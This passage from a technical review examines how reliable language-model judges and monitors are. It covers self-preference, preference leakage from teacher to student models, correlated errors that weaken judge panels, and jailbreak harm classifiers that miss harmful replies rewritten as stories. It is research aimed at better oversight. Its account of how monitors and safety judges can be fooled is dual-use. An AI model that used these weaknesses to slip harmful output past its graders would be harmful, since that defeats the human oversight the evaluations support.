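The tasks also differ in how easily a judgment can be checked. A reviewer can confirm whether a patch contains an insecure database query, but nobody can look up how original a set of story ideas is. A label may have more influence when the judge has less evidence. Chae and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. The label changed originality scores by 0.53 points and scores for coherence, which is easier to check, by 0.29. But for research proposals, it raised novelty scores and lowered feasibility scores, which simple favouritism would not explain.

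Neither explanation accounts for the large shifts when an action appears in the model's own turn. There the model sees the action, and whatever led up to it, as part of its own conversation. It may tend to stay consistent with its earlier replies, and simply being told in a fresh context that it took the action might not trigger that tendency. Hopkins and colleagues' finding that models judged lies better when asked about "the assistant" than about "you" would fit this, although their prompts also differed in other ways.

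To test these explanations, researchers could show the model the same patches and story selections in a user's turn and in its own turn. In each position, the text would be labelled as the model's own work, labelled as another model's work, or left unlabelled. If the model were still lenient about text in its own turn when told that another model had written it, position would matter more than belief about authorship.

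### Whether a model's own outputs are simply better

A model that rates its own outputs highly may be right. This is a serious problem for studies of self-preference, which compare different outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that self-preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text, but this doesn't show whether the preferred text was of higher quality. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between ratings given in a fresh context and in the model's own turn, because both ratings are of the same patch.

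Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract a gold judgement, an estimate of the true answer from three other language models. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and a rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards itself, the judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b). The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would prefer the answer with probability σ(δ), so the measure of bias is the average of

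σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

In practice, this is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, giving itself 52.3% of wins when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Without the gold win rate, the 52.3% would look like slight favouritism.

The measure has two weaknesses. The same bias looks smaller when one answer is much better. With b = 1, the difference is 23 percentage points if the answers are equally good, but 3 points if δ = 3. The gold judgements also contain errors. They agreed with human judgements on 74 of 100 pairs, and gave one model a win rate of 66% while human judgements gave it 63%. Qwen2.5-14B's measured bias of 2.1 points is smaller than that 3-point error.

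Tasks with checkable answers avoid the second weakness. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming. In mathematics, when exactly one of two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time.

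Both figures can be true because the model is rarely wrong. Suppose its own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses that answer in all 95. In the other five, it still chooses its own answer about four times. It is right about 96% of the time when it chooses its own answer, but it misses about four of its five mistakes, and that second figure matters more for a safety monitor.

### Another model's mistake as a control

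Even the 86% doesn't prove that the model favours itself. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with one that another model had given to the same question. They kept the better answer unchanged and calculated

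excess self-preference = Pr(judge picks its own bad answer) − Pr(judge picks another model's bad answer).

They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. In their rerun of the 2024 experiments on news summaries, the preference reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's.

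The control also overturns a conclusion about size. *Beyond the Surface* recommends larger judges, because measured bias fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. On the same collection of everyday requests, Roytburg and colleagues found the opposite trend:

| Judge | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
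| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was guessing. A judge that guesses picks its own answers about half the time, so if they should win only a few comparisons, subtracting the gold win rate leaves a difference of over 40 points even without favouritism. The larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favours their own answers.

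The average of 90% therefore understates the problem for strong judges. On factual questions, the excess was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the excess could arise because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing than those of the weaker models that failed the same question. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer, or only models of similar ability, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

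Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges choose between pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer whichever came first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most (+0.31), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most (−0.23).

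These results don't rule out the original objection. If LongCat's answers were more appealing than their scores suggest, any judge, including LongCat, would choose them often. The researchers could check how often the other judges chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs. Chae and colleagues made this kind of correction in their blind round, and it removed most of the apparent self-preference.

### A fresh context, hidden authorship or another model

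Khullar and colleagues' results support moving the review to a fresh context. The monitor that scored 0.89 and 0.92 on its own patches inside the conversation scored 0.99 on them outside it. A follow-up question needs less computation because it reuses computation from the conversation, but it misses more failures. A fresh context must still contain the evidence, so the airline would have to supply the bookings along with the assistant's reply.

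Chae and colleagues' results support hiding authorship, especially when a judge scores qualities that nobody can check. Removing phrases such as "your previous answer" is easy, but it may not be enough for ordinary text, because a judge could still recognise its own style. The story selections were designed to exclude that cue. Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on five separate qualities and took a majority vote, which reduced the measured bias by an average of 31.5%.

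Neither remedy helps when a judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This inability accounted for most of the apparent self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues examined. Fixing it requires a grader that can solve the problem, or tests and records that settle the answer. The self-preference that remains in large models is a reason to use a different model as the grader. But replacing Qwen2.5-72B would help little if the new grader made the same mistakes in mathematics and so accepted Qwen's wrong answers.

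## Graders related to the system by maker or training data

Using a different model as the grader doesn't guarantee that it is unrelated to the system it grades. Developers often train a language model on answers that a larger model wrote, and the larger model may later serve as the judge. Suppose the airline's supplier trained the chat assistant on replies from GPT-4o, and the airline then has GPT-4o check the assistant's work. GPT-4o would be grading a model that learned to write like it.

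Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, give that name to the bias that can result. A judge gives a model inflated scores because the judge is related to the data generator, the model that wrote the training data. They define three kinds of relatedness between the two:

- **Same model.** The judge and the data generator are identical.
- **Inheritance.** Developers made one by fine-tuning the other, or trained it on the other's outputs.
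- **Same family.** Both are versions of one product line, such as GPT, with a similar design and overlapping training data.

### Teachers that judge their own students

The main experiment tested the first kind:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. These copies are the students.
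3. Two students answered the same requests from two public benchmarks, and both of their teachers chose the better answer each time.
4. The researchers compared the win rates that the two teachers gave to each student.

They then repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-14B. Both small models came without instruction training, which might have included answers from other large models.

A student's bias is (W₁ − M) / M, where W₁ is the win rate it gets from its own teacher, W₂ is the win rate it gets from the other teacher, and M is the average of W₁ and W₂. The leakage score is the average bias of the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score is 24%.

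| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, but we can't tell from them which judge is biased. One student's wins are the other's losses, so both halves of the score measure the same disagreement between two judges. Gemini may be the only judge that favours its own student. Or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each likes the other's student as much as its own, and then a score near zero would hide a bias they share. Human verdicts on the same answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

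For the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also tested more distant relations, using Mistral students:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student wrote the training answers for a new student, and the original teacher judged the new one. Most of the bias remained. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges in the same-series test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro replaced them in the different-series test. The low score in the different-series test is weak evidence that distance within a family removes the bias, because the judges in that test are also weaker models, and a judge that often chooses at random will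 show little preference for any model.

The teachers' bias didn't depend on recognising their students, so hiding the author's name won't prevent it. When asked whether their own student had written an answer, the teachers were right only 41% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. The answers did contain traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

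Li and colleagues tested preferences between answers, not safety labels. They found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems. The airline should therefore worry less about a related judge that looks up whether a flight was cancelled than about one that decides whether a reply was misleading.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two models with no known relation can still make the same mistakes. Their rate of agreement is a poor measure of this, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the agreement that two independent models would reach. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on yes/no questions, then

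chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

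Under the agreement formula used earlier for hallucination labels, these two models are both wrong on 15% of the questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Three quarters of each model's mistakes are therefore shared. A tester who used one to grade the other would report 90% accuracy for a model that is right 80% of the time.

For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and factor in the probability each model assigns to each option. They used this version of their measure to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B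 had scored 51%.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this comes from ability, since better models resemble strong judges and also deserve higher marks. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge from another company will still have this bias if it resembles the evaluated model.

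### Company, architecture and accuracy

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and their co-authors compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard it happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

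A regression separated the influences on this rate. The accuracy row compares a pair of average models with a pair that are each one standard deviation more accurate:

| Difference between pairs | 349 models | 71 models (Helm) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

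On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer for whether two models make the same mistakes. This complicates the choice of a grader, because a more accurate one makes fewer mistakes but shares a larger fraction of them with other accurate models. The questions may explain some of this effect. Many of the mistakes strong models still make are probably on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, where even unrelated models would choose the same answer.

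Public information about a model's origins can be incomplete. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers who compared them knew of no publicly stated relation between them. A tester who relied only on the developers' documentation would have accepted the two models as unrelated.

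### Three graders and one mistake

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is a panel whose majority decides. Suppose that three graders are each wrong on 10% of yes/no cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel has reduced the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If its three graders had always made the same mistakes, the rate would have stayed at 10%.

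Real panels fall in between. The middle row below models graders that share one verdict in 39% of cases and decide independently in the rest, so any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.39.

| Graders' mistakes | Majority wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

The last column changes the most. A unanimous verdict is almost always right when the graders are independent, but wrong about once in 21 cases when they are correlated. A tester who sends only split decisions to a human would therefore leave many errors unchecked.

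The correlation of 0.39 comes from a real panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

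A panel of k = 9 judges with an average correlation of φ = 0.391 has 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
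| Choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly helped, and asking them to reason before giving a verdict raised the correlation to 0.456. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel, but a tester needs reliable labels to identify that judge.

Using judges from different companies reduced their shared errors only slightly. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60.

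Some of these shared errors may have arisen because the judges interpreted the task the same way. The judges had to choose between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and Kohli preferred these terms to plainer phrases such as "might be true". If the human annotators worked from plainer wording, the models could all disagree with them in the same way without having a blind spot. When all nine judges were wrong, about half the wrong labels were "contradiction". But the fourth task, which had a fixed answer key, gave only 1.99 effective votes, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

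Kohli also estimates that panels of people have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison is biased in people's favor, because the estimate draws labels at random from each item's pool of human answers, which leaves out any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes, and because the same pool supplied the answer key.

### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still make many of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, found 2.6 effective votes in a panel of 21 judge configurations. The average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so a model from another family added more to the panel than a new prompt for the same model. The panel also beat each of its members, so a panel with few effective votes can still be useful.

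The average correlation may understate how often models all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all missed the same 16 of 480 questions in one test and the same 6 of 200 in another. That is far more often than a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models. The excess remained when the pool had only one model per provider. The paper extends the measurement to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Questions that every model gets wrong are also the most likely to have a faulty answer key, so a person should check them before counting them as shared blind spots.

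*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some of that correlation comes from the events being forecast, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The 0.77 figure also isn't comparable with correlations between yes/no labels.

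### An audit of dependence

Before relying on a grader, a tester could measure whether it tends to fail on the same cases as the system being evaluated. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers two measures for this and applies them to 18 models from six families.

The first measure is based on joint failures, especially on questions that should have been easy. The researchers use the number of the other 16 models that got a question wrong to estimate its difficulty, and then the chance that each of the two models would fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing, they should both fail 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated. Joint failures above the expected rate raise the measure, and easy questions count more than hard ones. The second measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and shows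 whether they chose the same wrong option more often than its general popularity would predict.

The researchers then compared these measures with the behaviour of three judges on other questions. They counted a judge as too generous to a model if the judge's approvals were correct less often for that model than for models in general. Both measures predicted generosity moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a separate mathematics test. Plain correlation between the models' answers barely predicted generosity.

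However, this definition of generosity also depends on the evaluated model's accuracy. A judge might approve 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Its approvals would be correct 97% of the time for a model with 90% accuracy, but only 76% of the time for a model with 50% accuracy. The judge would appear to favour the weaker model only because that model gets more answers wrong. Unlike Goel and colleagues' analysis, these rank correlations don't control for accuracy.

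The first measure's correlation with generosity also depends on how much extra weight it gives to easy questions. On the mathematics test, the correlation was 0.44 at the researchers' preferred setting, 0.28 at the next one up, and 0.03 with no extra weight.

The audit has a more basic limit because it uses other models to define difficulty. If all 18 models share a blind spot, nearly all of them fail the questions that touch it, so the audit treats those questions as hard and joint failures on them as normal. It can find two models that are unusually alike, but it may miss the mistakes that all available graders would make.

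Kuai and colleagues also used their measures to give dependent judges less weight in a panel of three. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority vote to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so accounting for dependence added only 0.1 percentage points. On this evidence, the audit is useful for ruling out a bad grader, but a low score isn't proof that a grader is independent.

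### Evidence from outside the panel

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Each score is the sum of the reply's true quality and the judge's error. If three judges each give a reply 8 out of 10, the reply may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may have overrated it by 3. In both cases the scores are the same and the judges show no disagreement.

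Testers therefore need evidence from outside the panel, and that evidence has errors too. If they compare all the judges with a single imperfect reference, every mistake in the reference looks like a mistake the judges share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two references that work in different ways, such as an exact program and a judge from outside the panel. Their correction works only if the two references make unrelated errors.

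The rule for combining the outside evidence with the panel's votes also matters. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that average independence doesn't show which decisions a single vote can change. Suppose the airline gives two related judges and a search of the bookings one vote each. The search then decides the result only when the judges disagree, so if both judges accept the same false report, they outvote it. The search should override the judges on facts that the bookings record reliably.

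### The argument for a third-party judge

Michael and Anastasia Keeman of Keido Labs conclude in *aipsy-judge* that companies' own models shouldn't grade how chatbots treat people in distress. They call an independent judge, corrected by a psychologist, "the only structurally defensible grader for this task". They are promoting their own judge, so the argument needs checking against their data.

In the study, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 3,000 messages from the same three companies' models. The main evidence of favouritism is that Gemini scored messages from Google's model 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. But Gemini also scored the other companies' messages more leniently. The published averages allow a rough correction for this, if they all refer to the same overall score. Each entry below is a judge's average score minus the average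 of the other two judges.

| Judge | Own company's messages | Other companies' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Claude | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

After this correction, Claude prefers its own company's messages more strongly than Gemini does, though the paper describes Claude as mildly self-critical. The corrected figures don't prove favouritism, because Claude's messages may suit Claude's standards better. They support the general worry about models judging related models, but not the paper's account of which judge is at fault.

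The proposed replacement is still related to the three commercial judges. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemma, a Google model, trained on a weighted blend of the judges' scores, so it inherits from all three by Li and colleagues' definitions. The Keemans acknowledge that it can't correct a failure that all three judges share. For example, in one conversation, a user in crisis was holding blades, and the assistant replied warmly but didn't direct the user to help. The psychologist gave the reply 0 for empathy, while even the strictest judge gave it 4.

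The human correction comes from one psychologist, who works for the lab and helped design the scoring scheme. The Keemans acknowledge that they built the target scores themselves, and say their judge therefore beats any single commercial judge "by construction". Their figures don't support that claim. Agreement with the target was 0.75 for their judge, 0.59 for Gemini, and about 0.82 for both GPT-5 and Claude. The commercial judges have an advantage because the target is a blend of their scores, so the comparison can't show which judge is best.

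A third party has no commercial reason to favour the evaluated company, and the Keemans paid for the study themselves. But commercial independence doesn't prevent a judge from inheriting another model's errors. To support the stronger claim, they would need to compare their judge and the commercial ones with blind ratings by several psychologists who didn't help design the scheme. They report that a study with more than one human rater is under way.

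## Separate safety judges that fail on unfamiliar outputs

An independent grader can still mislabel outputs, even if it comes from another company, shares no training data with the system and never sees the system's verdict. Its developers checked it on particular kinds of text, so it has its own admissible domain, and its labels may be wrong outside that domain.

Jailbreak research relies heavily on such judges. A tester sends a model harmful requests, and an automated judge decides whether each reply is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful reply. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four published judges with human labels and concluded that the judges did no better on average than a coin toss.

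### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

The audit had five steps:

1. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. They put the requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, first directly and then with four kinds of attack.
3. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, scored every reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only replies that scored above 0.5.
4. People rated each of these replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.
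5. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained.

The researchers labelled 2,370 of the 6,642 replies themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. The paper describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those counts give the reverse percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also states that each rating from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before it. If so, the three harmful ratings can't make up more than 60% of the replies. StrongREJECT was therefore probably right about only 22% of the replies it flagged.

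For the main comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from each combination of model and attack, 2,746 in all, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What changed | Judge and replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | JailJudge on replies from Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC from 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Model | HarmBench classifier on replies to direct requests | 45% correct for Llama-3.1-8B, 58% for Gemma-3-27B |
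| Subject | average of the four judges | 57% correct on all requests, 70% on the 41 easiest |

The shifts also interact. Replies to direct requests were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama, but considerably easier when they came from the larger Gemma model. A developer who validated a judge on one model's replies could not have predicted its accuracy on the other's. When a judge's AUROC is near 0.5, moving the threshold wouldn't help much either.

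The figures for subject are less certain. A caption gives the average on all requests as 53%, not 57%. The researchers also used the judges' accuracy on the same labels to pick the 41 easiest requests, so part of the rise to 70% comes from selection. The same problem arises when a researcher uses the test data to choose a probe's layer.

### Replies that another judge had already flagged

Most jailbreak attempts fail, and many end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise as harmless. StrongREJECT removed most of those replies before a person saw them. The harmless replies that remained had already misled one judge, and they are likely to mislead others too.

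An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and two judges examine all of them:

| Replies | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 |
| Flagged by the first judge | 160 | 580 |
| Flagged by both judges | 120 | 380 |
| Flagged by the second judge only | 20 | 100 |

Of the 740 replies the first judge flags, 22% are harmful, the same share as for StrongREJECT. Among these replies, the second judge catches 75% of the harmful ones but also flags 66% of the harmless ones. On a sample of them with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, its accuracy would be 55%, hardly better than guessing. Over all 10,000 replies, it catches 70% of the harmful ones and flags only 5% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy on a similarly balanced sample would be 83%. A researcher who labelled only the replies flagged by the first judge would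 report 55% accuracy for the second.

Two other studies tested the HarmBench classifier without a filter of this kind. Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 replies, each labeled by three people. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, used a balanced sample of 100 replies from a collection that JailbreakBench's developers assembled to compare judges.

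| Study | Replies | HarmBench classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Gao | HarmBench's own validation set | 90% |
| Eiras and colleagues | JailbreakBench collection | 83% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B, direct requests, flagged by StrongREJECT | 58% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, direct requests, flagged by StrongREJECT | 45% |

These tests differ in more than the filter. The classifier has an advantage on the first set, because HarmBench's developers built that set to validate it. The labelling rules may also differ. Schwinn and colleagues' annotators rated whether a model was willing to comply, so malicious code that didn't run could still count as harmful. A judge that counts only usable help as harmful would label the same reply safe, and the audit would record an error.

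The near-chance accuracy was therefore measured on replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless, and not on everything a model writes. Later papers tend to leave this out. For example, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of safety judges in Chinese, says the audit found "substantial degradation" under distribution shift but doesn't mention the filter.

The result still matters to anyone who wants a second judge to confirm the first one's alarms, because the second judge would have to grade this kind of reply. Adding more judges would not solve the problem, since the four judges often made the same mistakes.

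The audit also can't estimate how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same fault in medicine. Schwinn and colleagues considered labelling these replies too expensive, since one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and most of them fail. A random sample would have cost much less. If people found no harmful replies in a random sample of 300 passed replies, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all passed replies were harmful. That could still mean up to about 1,000 missed harmful replies among 100,000 passed ones.

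### The same answer told as a story

Schwinn and colleagues compared replies from different models, which differ in content as well as style. Eiras and colleagues isolated style by having a language model rewrite each of their 100 replies as a bullet list, a news report and a story, keeping the meaning. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' labels and agreed with the original human labels on at least 99% of them, so the rewriting had hardly changed which replies people considered harmful.

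The table shows the share of the 50 harmful replies that each judge missed:

| Judge | Original | Bullet list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier missed six harmful replies in their original form and 18 when the replies were rewritten to read like stories. This is partly because it became more lenient in general, as it also flagged fewer harmless replies in story form (14%, down from 22%). That improvement offset only a third of the additional misses, so the classifier's overall accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. LLaMA Guard 3, by contrast, flagged more harmless replies in story form (18%, up from 12%).

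With 50 replies in each class, every reply counts for two points. The change for the HarmBench classifier is too large to be a fluke, but WildGuard's depends on just five replies. (The text gives WildGuard's increase as 12 points, though the table shows a rise of 10, from 2% to 12%.)

A change in style can therefore look like a change in safety. If a developer trained a model to answer in a more literary tone, the HarmBench classifier would flag fewer replies as harmful even if they contained just as much harmful information. The developer couldn't predict this from the judge's accuracy on the original replies, because WildGuard had the highest accuracy on those and still missed more stories than LLaMA Guard 3.

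*Judge Reliability Harness* describes a tool for finding such problems before a test. It edits replies in ways that preserve their meaning, which should leave the judge's score unchanged, and in ways that alter their meaning, which should change the score. Both are necessary because a judge that gave every reply the same score would pass the test with meaning-preserving edits. In preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, none was reliable on all four, and changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause failures.

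### Multiplying by the judge's precision

A judge that flags harmless replies inflates the attack success rate. Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that people confirm:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. Suppose one attack has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 0.25, and another has a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 0.70. The corrected rates are 22.5% and 35%, so the ranking reverses.

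To find out what the correction leaves uncorrected, let π be the true share of harmful replies, R the judge's recall and F its false-positive rate. Then

reported rate = πR + (1 − π)F.

Precision is πR divided by this rate, so the corrected rate is πR, the true rate multiplied by recall. The correction removes every false alarm, but if the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the corrected rate is half the true one.

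We can test this on real data from two studies in which people labelled both flagged and unflagged replies. One is Yang Gao's, and the other is *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which examines whether AI agents become less safe when they can remember earlier tasks. In the second study, a person checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, each pair having one reply with memory and one without. The rates below are calculated from the published counts or, for Yang Gao's judges, from the published precision and recall.

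| Judge | Replies | Reported harmful or unsafe | After correction | By human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | agents without memory | 13.3% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | agents with memory | 33.6% | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | jailbreak tests | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | jailbreak tests | 36.2% | 29.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | jailbreak tests | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45.3% |
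| Qwen2.5-3B | jailbreak tests | 3.0% | 2.7% | 45.3% |

The correction works almost perfectly for Claude and the HarmBench classifier because they missed no more than 5% of the harmful replies. For the other three judges, it moves the estimate further from the truth. These judges are small general-purpose models given written instructions, and their recall was between 6% and 65%. Yang Gao did not try to improve the instructions, so better wording might have raised recall. Nobody could detect this problem from the flagged replies alone. Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 94% of the replies it flagged, but it flagged only 50 of the 596, while people considered about 270 harmful.

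The corrected rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are therefore lower limits. The reported rates were too high only if StrongREJECT's false alarms outnumbered the harmful replies it missed. That seems likely, given its precision of about 22%, but it can't be confirmed without labels for the replies it marked as harmless. The ranking of attacks is also uncertain, because StrongREJECT may have missed more harm from some attacks than from others.

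Precision also has to be measured under the same conditions as the rate it is used to correct. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Claude's precision was 0.69 for agents without memory and 0.61 for agents with it. Using 0.69 for the agents with memory would give a corrected rate of 23.3%, whereas the person found 20.7%. Precision also falls when harmful replies are rarer, as it did for the airline's detector. The HarmBench classifier's precision of 0.835 comes from Yang Gao's data, where 45% of replies were harmful. With the same error rates, its precision would be only 0.11 on an attack that succeeded 2% of the time. A tester who has labeled examples of both harmful and harmless replies can correct for missed harm and false alarms together.

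### Attacks that search for a judge's approval

Many studies count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of its attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand and its mistakes are independent, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly be counted as successful, even against a model that refuses every time.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If precision is q and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N flagged replies is harmful is

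1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

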